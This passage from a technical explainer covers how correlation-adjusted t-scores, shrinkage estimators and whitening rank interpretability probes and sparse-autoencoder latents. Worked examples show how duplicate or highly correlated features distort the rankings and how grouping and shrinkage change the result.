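so minimising the distance means maximising that sum. Any whitening matrix has the form Q P^−½ V^−½, where Q is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), and the correlations between the whitened and original features are the entries of Q P^½. Let G be the matrix of P's eigenvectors and θᵢ its eigenvalues. The sum is then √θ₁ c₁₁ + √θ₂ c₂₂ + …, where the c's are the diagonal entries of GᵀQG. Since GᵀQG is also a rotation, none of these entries can exceed 1, and they all equal 1 only if Q is the identity matrix. That choice gives ZCA-cor.

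For A and D, each whitened probe has a correlation of 0.95 with its original. Kessy and colleagues also tried the methods on a standard dataset of four measurements of 150 iris flowers. The correlations between the four whitened features and their originals added up to 3.19 with ZCA-cor and 1.90 with PCA-cor. Under PCA-cor, the whitened features for petal length and petal width had correlations of only 0.05 and 0.08 with the original measurements, so a score for either would have had almost nothing to do with the petals. ZCA-cor keeps features closest to their originals on average, but an individual feature can still change noticeably, and the correlation for petal length was only 0.68.

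### Estimating the correlations

The formula needs the true correlation matrix, and researchers only have an estimate from a sample. When there are more features than examples, the sample correlation matrix R has eigenvalues of exactly zero and R^−½ doesn't exist. Zuber and Strimmer therefore use an estimator from Schäfer and Strimmer (2005), in *A Shrinkage Approach to Large-Scale Covariance Matrix Estimation and Implications for Functional Genomics*. It pulls every sample correlation rᵢⱼ between two different features toward zero by the same fraction λ:

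rᵢⱼ* = (1 − λ) rᵢⱼ

λ = (the sum of the estimated variances of all rᵢⱼ) / (the sum of all rᵢⱼ²)

λ is capped at 1. The variance of rᵢⱼ is its sampling variance, or how much it would vary from one sample to another. λ is therefore large when the correlations are mostly noise, and it approaches zero as the sample grows.

To estimate the variance of rᵢⱼ, one multiplies the two features' standardised deviations for each example k and calls the product wₖ. With w̄ for the mean of these products and n for the number of examples, the estimate is

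n/(n − 1)³ × Σₖ (wₖ − w̄)²

For the CAT score, the deviations must be from the mean of the example's own class.

The formula for λ comes from a general result by Ledoit and Wolf on minimising the expected squared error. It doesn't assume a normal distribution or require cross-validation. The shrunken matrix is invertible when λ is above zero, because it mixes R, which has no negative eigenvalues, with the identity matrix. Schäfer and Strimmer applied the method to 102 genes from the bacterium *E. coli*. The sample correlation matrix had only 8 non-zero eigenvalues, but after shrinkage with λ = 0.18, all 102 eigenvalues were positive.

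The variance formula treats the features' standard deviations as known exactly. Schäfer and Strimmer regard the resulting error as slight, which is reasonable for weak correlations but not for strong ones. If the outputs of A and D are normally distributed, the formula gives a variance of about (1 + 0.6²)/100 = 0.0136 for their correlation, while the true sampling variance is about (1 − 0.6²)²/100 = 0.0041. For these two probes alone, λ would be 0.038, over three times what it should be. The effect is small here, because a λ of 0.038 lowers the correlation only from 0.6 to 0.58.

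### Estimating the variances

The t-scores can also use shrunken variances. Opgen-Rhein and Strimmer (2007), in *Accurate Ranking of Differentially Expressed Genes by a Distribution-Free Shrinkage Approach*, pull each feature's variance vᵢ toward the median variance of all the features:

vᵢ* = λᵥ v_median + (1 − λᵥ) vᵢ

λᵥ = (the sum of the estimated variances of all vᵢ) / (the sum of all (vᵢ − v_median)²)

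λᵥ is also capped at 1. They also considered zero and the mean as targets, but found zero less efficient and the mean less robust. When λᵥ is 0, the result is the ordinary t-score, and when it is 1, the ranking matches that by mean difference, the usual first step for SAE latents.

Shrinking variances towards their median works well for genes, which are measured on a common scale, but the scale of a probe's output is arbitrary. A has a variance of 1 and D has 25, so the median is 13. If their outputs are normally distributed, λᵥ is about 0.04, which raises A's variance to about 1.5 and lowers its t-score from 5 to about 4. If D's output were divided by 5, both variances would be 1 and A would keep its t-score of 5. Anyone ranking a mixture of probes, neurons and latents should therefore standardise their outputs first or set λᵥ to 0.

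### Avoiding a large matrix root

A dictionary of 16,384 latents has a correlation matrix with 268 million entries, and finding its inverse square root directly would take a very long time. Zuber and Strimmer avoid this with an identity that exploits the form of the shrunken matrix, λI + (1 − λ)R. Dividing it by λ gives I + UMUᵀ, where the m columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions in which the sample varies, and M is an m × m matrix. The identity is

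(I + UMUᵀ)^−½ = I − U(I − (I + M)^−½)Uᵀ

In every direction outside those m, the sample has no variation and the matrix acts like the identity, so only the small matrix I + M needs a root. With 100 statements and two class means subtracted, m is at most 98, so this matrix is no larger than 98 × 98. A final division by √λ reverses the earlier scaling. One can also apply the right-hand side directly to the vector of t-scores, without storing the large matrix.

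### Choosing a cutoff

Researchers who want a shortlist also need to decide how many features to keep. Ahdesmäki and Strimmer base this decision on the local false discovery rate, the probability that a feature with a given score is null, meaning that it doesn't help separate the classes. To estimate it, they model the observed scores as a mixture of null and informative features. If an estimated 40 of the 50 features with scores near 3 are null, the estimated rate at a score of 3 is 0.8.

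Ahdesmäki and Strimmer argue that a classifier should drop a feature only if it is very probably null. A biologist listing genes that differ between patients and healthy people might keep only those with a false discovery rate below 0.2, but they consider this too strict for building a classifier. They instead discard a feature only if its false nondiscovery rate, which is 1 minus the false discovery rate, is below 0.2. This keeps all features with a false discovery rate below 0.8. On a prostate cancer dataset with 6,033 genes, CAT scores gave 62 genes under the strict rule and 131 under the looser one, and the larger set classified patients more accurately.

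The method needs enough null features to estimate how their scores are distributed. A dictionary with thousands of latents will usually have enough, but a set of twenty probes all trained to detect truth may have none, which would make the estimated rates nearly meaningless. For such a small set, choosing the cutoff by accuracy on held-out data is safer.

### More than two classes, and numerical labels

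Some concepts have several classes, such as the language of a text. Ahdesmäki and Strimmer then compare the mean of each class k with the pooled mean of all the examples:

CATₖ = P^−½ [(1/nₖ − 1/n) V]^−½ (μₖ − μ_pool)

The second fraction is subtracted because the examples in class k also count toward the pooled mean, so the two means tend to vary together. Each feature now has one score per class, and features are ranked by the sum of their squared scores. An older method, PAM, ranks them by their largest absolute t-score, which ignores any other classes that a feature helps to distinguish. With two classes, a feature's two CAT scores have opposite signs and the same size as its ordinary CAT score, so the ranking doesn't change.

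Other labels are numerical, such as a toxicity rating from 0 to 100. For these, Zuber and Strimmer define the correlation-adjusted correlation, or CAR score:

CAR = P_total^−½ r

where r holds each feature's correlation with the label. The squared CAR scores add up to the proportion of the label's variance that a linear regression on all the features explains.

P_total, the correlation matrix over the whole dataset, includes the correlation due to the shared label, so the CAR score is a poor substitute for the CAT score when there are two classes. If the labels of the 100 statements were coded as 0 and 1, the CAR score would give D 12% of the total squared score, while the CAT score gives it 10%. The difference would be larger for probes that separate the classes better.

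### Software

Strimmer and colleagues maintain three free packages for the statistical language R.

| Package | Main functions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| st | shrinkcat.stat | CAT scores for two classes |
| sda | catscore, sda.ranking | CAT scores for two or more classes, with cutoffs and an LDA classifier |
| care | carscore | CAR scores for numerical labels |

The sda package is the most complete for ranking probes or latents. Its manual, *Shrinkage Discriminant Analysis and CAT Score Variable Selection* (Ahdesmaki, Zuber and colleagues, 2025), describes the settings. The user supplies the class labels and a matrix with one row per example and one column per feature. The package estimates the shrinkage intensities unless the user sets them, using `lambda` for the correlations and `lambda.var` for the variances. Setting `diagonal=TRUE` returns ordinary t-scores for comparison.

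Two of the package's defaults can make its results differ from the formulas above. First, the package shrinks the estimated class shares toward equality, which rescales the scores when the classes differ in size but doesn't change the ranking when there are only two classes. Setting `lambda.freqs=0` turns this off. Second, with three or more classes, the package ranks features by a weighted sum of squared CAT scores. Setting `ranking.score="avg"` selects the unweighted version.

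Most interpretability researchers work in Python, where the covar package includes Schäfer and Strimmer's correlation estimator. The remaining steps take only a few lines of code.

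## Does the score count shared information only once?

The score counts shared information only once for a set of features as a whole, because the squared CAT scores add up to Hotelling's T², which barely grows when near-copies join the set. But each copy gets only part of that total, so every copy of a strong probe can rank below a weaker probe that has no copies. Scoring the copies as a group corrects the order, as long as the group takes up only one place in the list.

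### Why the squared scores add up to T²

The proof starts from the formula for T²:

T² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ / (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

With 50 examples in each class, this is 25 times the squared separation. Substituting V^−½P⁻¹V^−½ for Σ⁻¹ turns it into tᵀP⁻¹t, where t is the vector of t-scores. Since P^−½ is symmetric, the sum of the squared CAT scores is

(P^−½t)ᵀ(P^−½t) = tᵀP^−½P^−½t = tᵀP⁻¹t = T²

The sum of the squared t-scores is tᵀt, which leaves out P⁻¹. It equals T² when the features are uncorrelated, and it is too large for probes with similar t-scores and positive correlations. It can also be too small, as in the earlier suppressor example, where D had a t-score of 0 and a correlation of 0.6 with A. The squared t-scores there add up to 25, but T² is 25/(1 − 0.6²), or 39.1.

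Statisticians have reached this division of T² in different ways. Garthwaite and Koch (2016), in *Evaluating the Contributions of Individual Variables to a Quadratic Form*, wanted to know which variables make a T² large. They looked for uncorrelated variables as close as possible to the originals and obtained the same formula. Chang and Chen (2025), in *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings*, note that the squared CAR score also had a predecessor in research on the relative importance of predictors. Garthwaite and Koch do not think there is one correct division. Symmetry determines the division in some simple cases, such as two correlated features with equal t-scores, but otherwise several divisions can be reasonable.

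### Five copies and an independent probe

Suppose five probes for truth each have t = 6, and every pair has a within-class correlation of 0.95. Probe C from before has t = 4, and its errors are independent of theirs.

Multiplying the vector of five t-scores by P turns each 6 into 6 + 4 × 0.95 × 6 = 4.8 × 6, so multiplying it by P^−½ divides each score by √4.8. Each copy therefore has a CAT score of 6/√4.8 = 2.74, which squares to 7.5. The five squared CAT scores add up to 37.5, compared with 180 for the squared t-scores. A single copy would have a T² of 36 by itself, so the other four together add only 1.5.

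Probe C is uncorrelated with the others, so it keeps its score of 4. It now ranks first, even though any one of the five copies separates true from false statements better than C does.

For k copies with correlation ρ, the same calculation gives each copy a CAT score of t/√(1 + (k − 1)ρ). The table shows how the score changes with k.

| Number of copies | Sum of squared t-scores | Sum of squared CAT scores (T²) | CAT score of each copy |
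|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36.0 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 72 | 36.9 | 4.30 |
| 3 | 108 | 37.2 | 3.52 |
| 5 | 180 | 37.5 | 2.74 |
| 10 | 360 | 37.7 | 1.94 |
| 100 | 3,600 | 37.9 | 0.62 |

The total never exceeds 36/0.95, or 37.9, however many copies there are, but each copy's score keeps falling as more are added. Once there are three copies, C scores higher than each of them. With ten, each copy scores 1.94, just below 1.96, the usual cutoff for significance at the 5% level. A researcher who applied that cutoff to individual scores would discard all ten copies and most of the evidence about truth.

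CAT scores divide shared information equally among the five copies, giving each a squared score of 7.5. This happens because the method removes the features' effects on one another simultaneously, as Zuber and Strimmer explain in their paper on CAR scores. The manual page for *shrinkcat.stat* can be misread on this point, because it says the score describes a feature's contribution "after removing the effect of all other features". If that meant what one copy adds to the other four, the squared score would be about 0.1, since T² is 37.4 with four copies and 37.5 with five.

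Any other formula that divides all of T² among the probes has the same problem. The five copies are interchangeable, so a fair rule must give each a fifth of 37.5, which is 7.5. The conflict is even clearer with exact copies. If a probe has a T² of 36, duplicating it leaves T² at 36. Scores that add up to T² and treat the copies alike must give each one 18, so the original loses half its credit although it hasn't changed.

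*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) proposes a measure with "duplication invariance", meaning that copying features doesn't change the scores. A feature's score is the largest improvement it makes to any set of other features. If performance is measured by T², each of the five copies would get 36 and C would get 16. This returns the strong probes to the top of the ranking, but copies fill the first five places again, and the scores add up to 196 when the joint evidence is only 53.5.

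### Grouped scores

Zuber and Strimmer deal with copies by giving a set of correlated features a shared score:

grouped CAT score = √(sum of the squared CAT scores in the set)

Each member also keeps the sign of its own CAT score. The five copies have a grouped score of √37.5 = 6.12, so they rank above C again. This score is only slightly higher than the t-score of 6 that one copy has alone.

But if the list shows every member of the group, the five copies take the first five places, as they do with t-scores. The next table adds probe E, which has t = 3 and independent errors, and shows how much evidence a researcher would get by keeping the top one, two or three probes.

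| Ranking | Order | T² of top 1 | T² of top 2 | T² of top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-score | copies, C, E | 36 | 36.9 | 37.2 |
| CAT score | C, E, copies | 16 | 25 | 61 |
| Grouped CAT score, all members listed | copies, C, E | 36 | 36.9 | 37.2 |
| Grouped CAT score, one copy listed | one copy, C, E | 36 | 52 | 61 |

Ranking probes by their individual CAT scores gives a good selection only when the list has room for three probes. Listing one copy to represent the whole group gives the best selection at every list length.

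Zuber and Strimmer suggest grouping a feature with all others whose correlation with it is at least 0.85 in absolute value. They call this threshold conservative and expect most genes to be in a group of their own. They recommend grouped scores when a histogram of the correlations shows very highly correlated features. In effect, they concede that individual CAT scores are not enough to rank such features. Decorrelation removes the double counting from the total, but someone still has to decide which features to treat as the same.

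In their own example, two highly correlated pairs fill the top four places. They compared 518 metabolites in 12 samples of localised prostate cancer and 14 of metastatic cancer. Nicotinamide and a compound labelled X-5207 ranked in the first two places, and guanosine and X-3390 in the next two. Each pair had a correlation of 0.94. Of the four, only X-3390 was in the top ten by t-score. At that correlation, adding a copy with an equal t-score would raise a group's score by only about 1%, so the pairs must have risen for another reason, such as differences between their members or correlations with other metabolites.

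The groups built around each feature can also overlap. Suppose probes at layers 10, 15 and 20 all have t = 6. The layer 15 probe has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the others, which have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. The CAT scores are 4.49 for layers 10 and 20 and 2.15 for layer 15. Under the 0.85 rule, layer 15's group contains all three probes, layer 10's group contains layers 10 and 15, and layer 20's group contains layers 15 and 20. The grouped scores are then 6.71 for layer 15 and 4.98 for the others. Grouping moves the most redundant probe from last place to first, and the squared grouped scores add up to 94.6, although T² is 45.

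Separate clusters avoid this double counting. Any two features whose correlation is above the threshold go into the same cluster, so the three layers would form one cluster with a score of 6.71. However, a long chain of neighbouring layers could form a single cluster even if the first and last layers have little in common. According to the change log on R-universe, the st package gained a grouping threshold in 2009 and a choice between overlapping groups and separate clusters in 2010. `shrinkcat.stat` lost its neighbourhood options in 2011, so its users now have to form the groups themselves.

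Groups of different sizes also need different standards, because T² grows by chance as a group gets larger. For s features that carry no class information, the average T² is

ms/(m − s − 1), where m = n₊ + n₋ − 2

if the features are normally distributed and the sample correlations are unshrunk. With 100 statements, this is about 1 for a single probe, 5.3 for five probes and 25.5 for twenty. Twenty useless probes would therefore typically have a grouped score of about 5, the same as probe A's t-score. Zuber and Strimmer's paper on CAR scores gives the F-distribution needed to convert T² into a p-value, which allows a fairer comparison.

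Garthwaite and Koch's alternative to grouping is to replace correlated variables with their average and the differences between them. For the five copies, the average would get all 37.5 and the differences nothing. Garthwaite and Koch consider this step when a decorrelated variable has a correlation of 0.8 or less with its original. That correlation is only 0.62 for each of the five copies, so an individual score describes a variable noticeably different from the original probe.

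Their example compares 100 female and 102 male athletes on nine measurements. Two of these, body fat and skin-fold thickness, have a correlation of 0.97. The average of the two standardised measurements accounted for 24% of T², and the difference between them accounted for 28%. So two features can be very highly correlated without either being dispensable.

### Copies still move credit between groups

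Grouping also leaves the scores dependent on how many copies there are. Suppose A and B both have t = 6 and their correlation is 0.5. T² is 48, and by symmetry each gets half of it, so each has a CAT score of √24 ≈ 4.90.

Now add an exact copy of A. P^−½ no longer exists, because P has an eigenvalue of zero. Chang and Chen handle this for CAR scores by using only the directions in which the features vary, and the same approach works here. In the remaining two directions, one for the sum of A and its copy and one for B, the correlation matrix becomes

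[2, 0.5√2; 0.5√2, 1]

with the semicolon separating its two rows. The corresponding t-scores are 6√2 and 6. Multiplying them by the inverse square root of this matrix gives 5.12 for A and its copy together and 4.67 for B. The squares are 26.2 and 21.8, which still add up to 48, but A and its copy now hold 54.6% of the total.

With five exact copies of A in the set, their share would be 60.1%, and with a hundred it would be 70.9%. The limit is 75%, where A's group keeps the full 36 that A has alone and B gets only the 12 it adds. This happens because the whitening method keeps the decorrelated features as close as possible to the originals on average. Each extra copy of A gives A more weight in that average, so the method changes A's signal less and B's more.

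*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) proposes as an axiom that adding a redundant feature should leave the scores of all existing features unchanged. The CAT score violates this axiom for both probes, since A falls from 4.90 to 3.62 and B from 4.90 to 4.67. Grouping A with its copy gives them a joint score of 5.12 rather than the original 4.90. Recovering the original division between A and B requires removing or merging the copies before calculating the scores.

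Copies of a probe don't change the scores of groups that are uncorrelated with them. If every correlation between two groups is zero, P consists of two separate blocks, and so does P^−½. Each group's scores then depend only on its own t-scores and correlations. This is why C kept its score of 4 whether it was ranked with one strong probe or a hundred copies of that probe. In practice, probes on the same activations will seldom have correlations of exactly zero, so copies will usually shift some credit between groups.

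### Credit for features that add nothing

The same sharing of credit explains why the CAT score violates proper exclusion. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, lists this among four criteria for dividing up what a regression explains:

- **Proper decomposition:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Non-negativity:** no share is below zero.
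- **Exclusion:** a feature with zero weight gets nothing.
- **Inclusion:** a feature with nonzero weight gets something.

Squared CAT and CAR scores meet the first two. They fail the third whenever a feature with zero weight is correlated strongly enough with a useful one. For example, probe D's CAT score of 1.58 would rank it above an independent probe with t = 1.5, even though only the independent probe adds evidence.

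They can also fail the fourth criterion. If D's t-score were 1.67 instead of 3, its CAT score would be 1.186 × 1.67 − 0.395 × 5, which is zero. Yet including D would raise T² from 25 to 27.8, so D would add evidence but score zero. Grömping conjectured that any non-trivial measure that meets the first two criteria would also meet the fourth, but the same cancellation can happen with CAR scores.

Zuber and Strimmer defend violating exclusion with a simulation in which five of the eight variables have a coefficient of zero. Those five have nonzero CAR scores because they correlate with the three useful variables, but together they get only about 7% of the explained variance, and all five rank below the useful ones. The violation doesn't harm the ranking in this simulation, but probe D shows that it can in other cases.

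Grömping considers exclusion reasonable if the aim is prediction and all the features with nonzero weights are available, but less convincing if the aim is to find causes. Suppose an early layer passes information about truth to a later one, and a probe on the later layer captures all of it. A probe on the early layer would have zero weight, although changing the early activation could change everything after it. It would also have zero weight if it only correlated with the later probe and had no influence on it. The regression is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the early probe should get credit.

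Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, separate the two aims by taking a feature's smallest contribution instead of the average that Shapley values use. In their example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ influences the outcome directly. The Shapley values are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, although X₁ and X₂ add nothing once X₃ is known. The smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 1. They prove that the smallest contribution identifies redundant features if a feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. Suppressors violate that condition because they add nothing alone but help in combination with another feature.

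Strict exclusion has its own problem with copies. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose that a feature should have zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. Five exact copies would then all score zero, because each is redundant given the other four. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, and suggest filtering out repeated features or choosing one to represent each group beforehand. Near-copies satisfy this assumption but can still get tiny scores. Each of the five probes with a correlation of 0.95 adds only 0.1 to the T² of the other four, so ranking by unique contributions would put them even further below C than the CAT score does.

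## What happens when correlations are very high or poorly estimated?

Very high correlations magnify small differences between near-copies, so one probe can get a much higher CAT score than another with almost the same t-score. This mostly affects small sets of probes for one concept. When correlations are poorly estimated, shrinkage pulls them toward zero, and the CAT scores move back toward ordinary t-scores, which count the same information several times. This is mostly a problem for large SAE dictionaries.

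### Near-copies with unequal t-scores

The five copies of a probe in the earlier example all had the same t-score. Suppose instead that two probes have t-scores of 6.0 and 5.4. For two features, the CAT scores are

CAT₁ = ½ [(t₁ + t₂)/√(1 + ρ) + (t₁ − t₂)/√(1 − ρ)]

CAT₂ = ½ [(t₁ + t₂)/√(1 + ρ) − (t₁ − t₂)/√(1 − ρ)]

As ρ approaches 1, the first term in each bracket hardly changes, but the second grows without limit.

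| Within-class correlation | CAT score of first probe | CAT score of second probe | T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 5.40 | 65.2 |
| 0.8 | 4.92 | 3.58 | 37.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.08 | 3.19 | 36.0 |
| 0.95 | 5.42 | 2.74 | 36.9 |
| 0.99 | 7.04 | 1.04 | 50.7 |
| 0.999 | 13.52 | −5.46 | 212.5 |

T² is lowest at a correlation of 0.9, where the second probe adds nothing to the first. Above that, LDA gives the second probe a negative weight, which cancels noise in the first. At 0.99, the decorrelated version of the first probe is 5.35 times its standardised output minus 4.65 times the second probe's. The score of 7.04 is for that combination, and the first probe alone still has a t-score of 6.

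Sampling error could explain some of these gaps. If the correlations and standard deviations are known, the errors in the t-scores have covariance matrix P. The errors in the CAT scores then have covariance matrix P^−½PP^−½, which is the identity matrix, so each CAT score has a standard error of 1 and the gap between two of them has a standard error of √2, or about 1.41. The gap of 6.0 at a correlation of 0.99 is over four standard errors, so the two probes really differ. The gap of 2.7 at 0.95 is only 1.9 standard errors and could be chance.

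When probes are true copies, the whole gap between their scores is due to chance. Suppose two equally good probes have a correlation of 0.99 and get t-scores of 5.8 and 5.6, an unremarkable difference. Their CAT scores are 5.04 and 3.04, and probe C, with t = 4 and independent errors, ranks between them. The five copies with a correlation of 0.95 each had a CAT score of 2.74. In repeated samples, the highest of the five would average about 3.9 and the lowest about 1.6, and a different copy could come first each time.

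### The grouping property

In their paper on CAR scores, Zuber and Strimmer seem to say the opposite, that highly correlated features have nearly identical scores. They call this the "grouping property", after a similar property of the elastic net, a regression method that combines L1 and L2 penalties. Their formula for two features is

score₁² − score₂² = (β₁² − β₂²) √(1 − ρ²)

where the β's are standardised regression coefficients. The same formula holds for CAT scores if β = P⁻¹t. If the β's stay fixed, the difference shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1. But the β's depend on ρ, and substituting P⁻¹t for them gives

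score₁² − score₂² = (t₁² − t₂²) / √(1 − ρ²)

This grows without limit if the t-scores stay fixed. Both formulas are correct, but they describe different changes. If the t-scores stay at 6.0 and 5.4 while the correlation rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the β's go from 8.9 and −3.1 to 32.9 and −27.1. If the β's stay at 8.9 and −3.1 instead, the t-scores become 5.88 and 5.76, and the CAT scores become 4.72 and 3.52.

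The grouping property applies to noisy copies. If the second probe is the first plus noise unrelated to the concept, its t-score is ρ times the first probe's, and the β's are 6 and 0 however much noise there is. The CAT scores converge as the correlation rises, from 4.86 and 3.52 at 0.95 to 4.53 and 3.93 at 0.99. But when the t-scores and correlations are measured from data, the gap between the t-scores may not close as the correlation rises.

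The same distinction matters for what Zuber and Strimmer call antagonistic variables, which are positively correlated but have coefficients of opposite sign. They conclude that such variables will rank at the bottom. But if the t-scores are held fixed, two probes with t-scores of 0.6 and −0.6 and a correlation of 0.99 have CAT scores of 6 and −6.

### Does the score still belong to the feature?

As shown earlier, the correlation between a decorrelated feature and its own original is the corresponding diagonal entry of P^½. For k features that all have correlation ρ with one another, this is

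[√(1 + (k − 1)ρ) + (k − 1)√(1 − ρ)] / k

As ρ approaches 1, it falls to 1/√k.

| Number of copies | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.99 | Limit as ρ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Zuber and Strimmer's description of the CAT score as the individual contribution of each feature is reasonable when the diagonal entry is near 1, but it fails for near-copies. A decorrelated feature's squared correlations with all the originals add up to 1, so each can be read as the share it has in common with that original. With five copies at ρ = 0.95, the share is 38% for its own original and 62% for the other four combined. As ρ approaches 1, the five shares become equal, and the score describes the group rather than any one feature.

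A probe's CAT score can even have the opposite sign from its t-score. At a correlation of 0.999, the probe with a t-score of 5.4 has a CAT score of −5.46, and someone who read that sign literally would conclude that the probe responds to false statements. In the CAR paper, Zuber and Strimmer argue that a decorrelated feature must have the same sign as its original because P^−½ is positive definite. But positive definiteness only guarantees that the products of each feature with its decorrelated version have a positive sum, and one of the products can still be negative.

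### How shrinkage brings back overcounting

So far the correlations were known exactly. With estimated correlations, the shrinkage intensity λ lowers every correlation by the same fraction. For k exact copies with the same t-score, each correlation falls from 1 to 1 − λ. Each copy's CAT score is then t/√(1 + (k − 1)(1 − λ)), and their squares add up to

k t² / (1 + (k − 1)(1 − λ))

The correct total is t², since the copies all carry the same information. The formula gives t² when λ = 0 and kt², the same as for ordinary t-scores, when λ = 1. For any λ in between, the total can't exceed t²/(1 − λ), however many copies there are. The next table shows the totals for copies with t = 6, where the correct total is always 36.

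| λ | 5 copies | 100 copies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| 0.2 | 42.9 | 44.9 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 71.3 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 128.6 | 330.3 | 360 |

A small λ does little harm to the total and makes the scores of near-copies more stable. It keeps every eigenvalue of the correlation matrix at or above λ, which limits how much the method can magnify a difference between near-copies. For the probes with t-scores of 6.0 and 5.4 and a correlation of 0.99, a λ of 0.02 changes the CAT scores from 7.04 and 1.04 to 5.80 and 2.32.

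### One λ for every pair

λ compares the variances of the correlations with their squares across all pairs, so it depends on the typical pair of features, even if the copies are nothing like it.

A small set of probes for one concept gets a low λ. For five exact copies and 100 statements, each correlation has an estimated variance of about 2/100 and a squared value of 1, so λ is about 0.02. The total for the copies is then 36.6, close to the correct 36.

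Correlations are much weaker in a large SAE dictionary. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained a dictionary of 20,480 latents on GPT-2 large, with an average of 64 firing per token, and measured how often each pair fired together over 35 million tokens. The mean absolute correlation between latents' firing was 0.0023. About three quarters of the pairs had a slightly negative correlation, and the most strongly correlated pairs reached about 0.13.

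With correlations this weak, each sample correlation has a variance of about 1/n for n examples, so

λ ≈ (1/n) / (1/n + mean squared true correlation)

Levinson's figures don't include the mean squared correlation. If every correlation had magnitude 0.0023, it would be 0.0023², but a few stronger pairs could make it much higher. The table therefore also shows the result for a typical magnitude of 0.01. The totals are for a dictionary containing five exact copies, each with t = 6.

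| Examples | λ if the typical correlation is 0.0023 | Total for five copies | λ if it is 0.01 | Total for five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 176 | 0.91 | 132 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 150 | 0.50 | 60 |
| 100,000 | 0.65 | 76 | 0.09 | 39 |

With 1,000 examples, the total is several times the correct 36 under either assumption, and the ranking is close to the ranking by t-scores. The copies barely affect λ because they make up only 10 of about 210 million pairs. These figures are rough because Levinson measured whether latents fired rather than how strongly, and did not subtract class means.

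Strongly correlated latents are more likely when a researcher pools latents from several dictionaries. Levinson also trained a second type of SAE and compared it with the first. On Gemma 2 9B, a latent for "cookies" in one dictionary had a correlation of 0.875 with a latent for web-privacy cookies in the other. A pool of two dictionaries could contain many such pairs and still have a λ close to 1.

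Because λ depends on every pair, adding unrelated features can change a probe's score. Ranking the five probes together with Levinson's dictionary, using the same 100 statements, raises λ from 0.02 to at least 0.99 and each probe's CAT score from 2.7 to about 5.9 or more. If the correlations were known, adding features uncorrelated with a group would not change the group's scores, but shrinkage removes that guarantee.

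### Too few examples and singular matrices

Without shrinkage, the estimates fail well before the correlation matrix becomes singular. With 100 statements, the earlier formula gives an average T² of about 104 for a set of 50 features that carry no class information, and 1,260 for a set of 90.

For the shrunken score, Zuber and Strimmer say the correlations are often reliable enough when there are fewer than about 100 features per example. With very few examples and no prior knowledge of the correlations, they recommend ordinary t-scores with shrunken variances. With 1,000 genes, they saw no benefit from CAT scores at three examples per class (167 features per example), but they did see a benefit at eight per class (63 features per example). Ahdesmäki and Strimmer also recommend ignoring correlations for extremely high-dimensional data.

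By this rule, 205 examples would be enough for Levinson's 20,480 latents, but even with 1,000, λ would still be above 0.9 and the correction for copies would be weak. λ can be lower for genes, even with few samples, because genes often have many moderate correlations. In one of Zuber and Strimmer's artificial datasets, 100 genes have pairwise correlations of 0.7 and the other 900 have pairwise correlations of 0.3, and λ would be about 0.5 with only 16 samples. For SAE latents, it therefore makes more sense to check λ itself than to rely on the number of features per example.

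The formula for λ also treats every example as independent, but neighbouring tokens in a document are not. 100,000 tokens from 200 documents contain less information than 100,000 separate texts, so the formula would underestimate the error in the correlations and set λ too low. Suvorikova and colleagues instead treat each document as one draw in their method for comparing dictionaries, and resample whole documents to estimate uncertainty.

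More data can't help if the features are linearly dependent, which can happen without any high pairwise correlation. Suppose a latent in a small dictionary corresponds to four latents in a larger one, each firing on a different quarter of the original's inputs. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model of splitting, the similarity between the original latent and each piece is the square root of the piece's share of those inputs, so 0.5 here. If the latents fire rarely, the within-class correlation is also about 0.5, and the pieces are nearly uncorrelated with one another. But the original latent is exactly the sum of its pieces, so the correlation matrix P is singular.

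If the original latent has t = 6, each of its four pieces has a t-score of about 3. Computed using only the directions in which the features vary, the CAT scores are 4.24 for the original and 2.12 for each piece. The squares of the five scores add up to the correct total of 36. However, an independent probe with t = 4.5 would outrank all five latents, and grouping features at Zuber and Strimmer's threshold of 0.85 wouldn't prevent this.

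### When sparse latents break LDA's assumptions

LDA assumes that features are normally distributed with the same covariance in each class. The outputs of linear probes may come fairly close to this, but most SAE latents are zero on most inputs and positive on the rest. Even without normality, the sum of squared CAT scores measures how far a linear classifier can separate the class means relative to the average spread within the classes. But interpreting the scores as contributions to the log-odds requires normality, as do the usual p-values.

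Unequal covariances are a more serious problem for measuring redundancy. Suppose two latents detect French, but one also fires on some Spanish texts and the other on some Italian ones. Their correlation might be 0.9 on French texts and 0 on other texts. If the latents vary equally in both classes, the pooled correlation is 0.45 when half the texts are French and 0.09 when a tenth are. If both t-scores are 6, each latent's CAT score would be 4.98 in the first case and 5.75 in the second, so the same latents look less redundant when the concept is rare.

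Rare latents can also look redundant by chance. If 1,000 latents each fire on one of 1,000 tokens, chosen at random, about 500 pairs will fire on the same token and have a sample correlation of 1. A grouping rule would merge these pairs even if the latents are unrelated. Leaving out latents that fire on only a few examples avoids most of these false matches, but it also removes any latent for a very rare concept.

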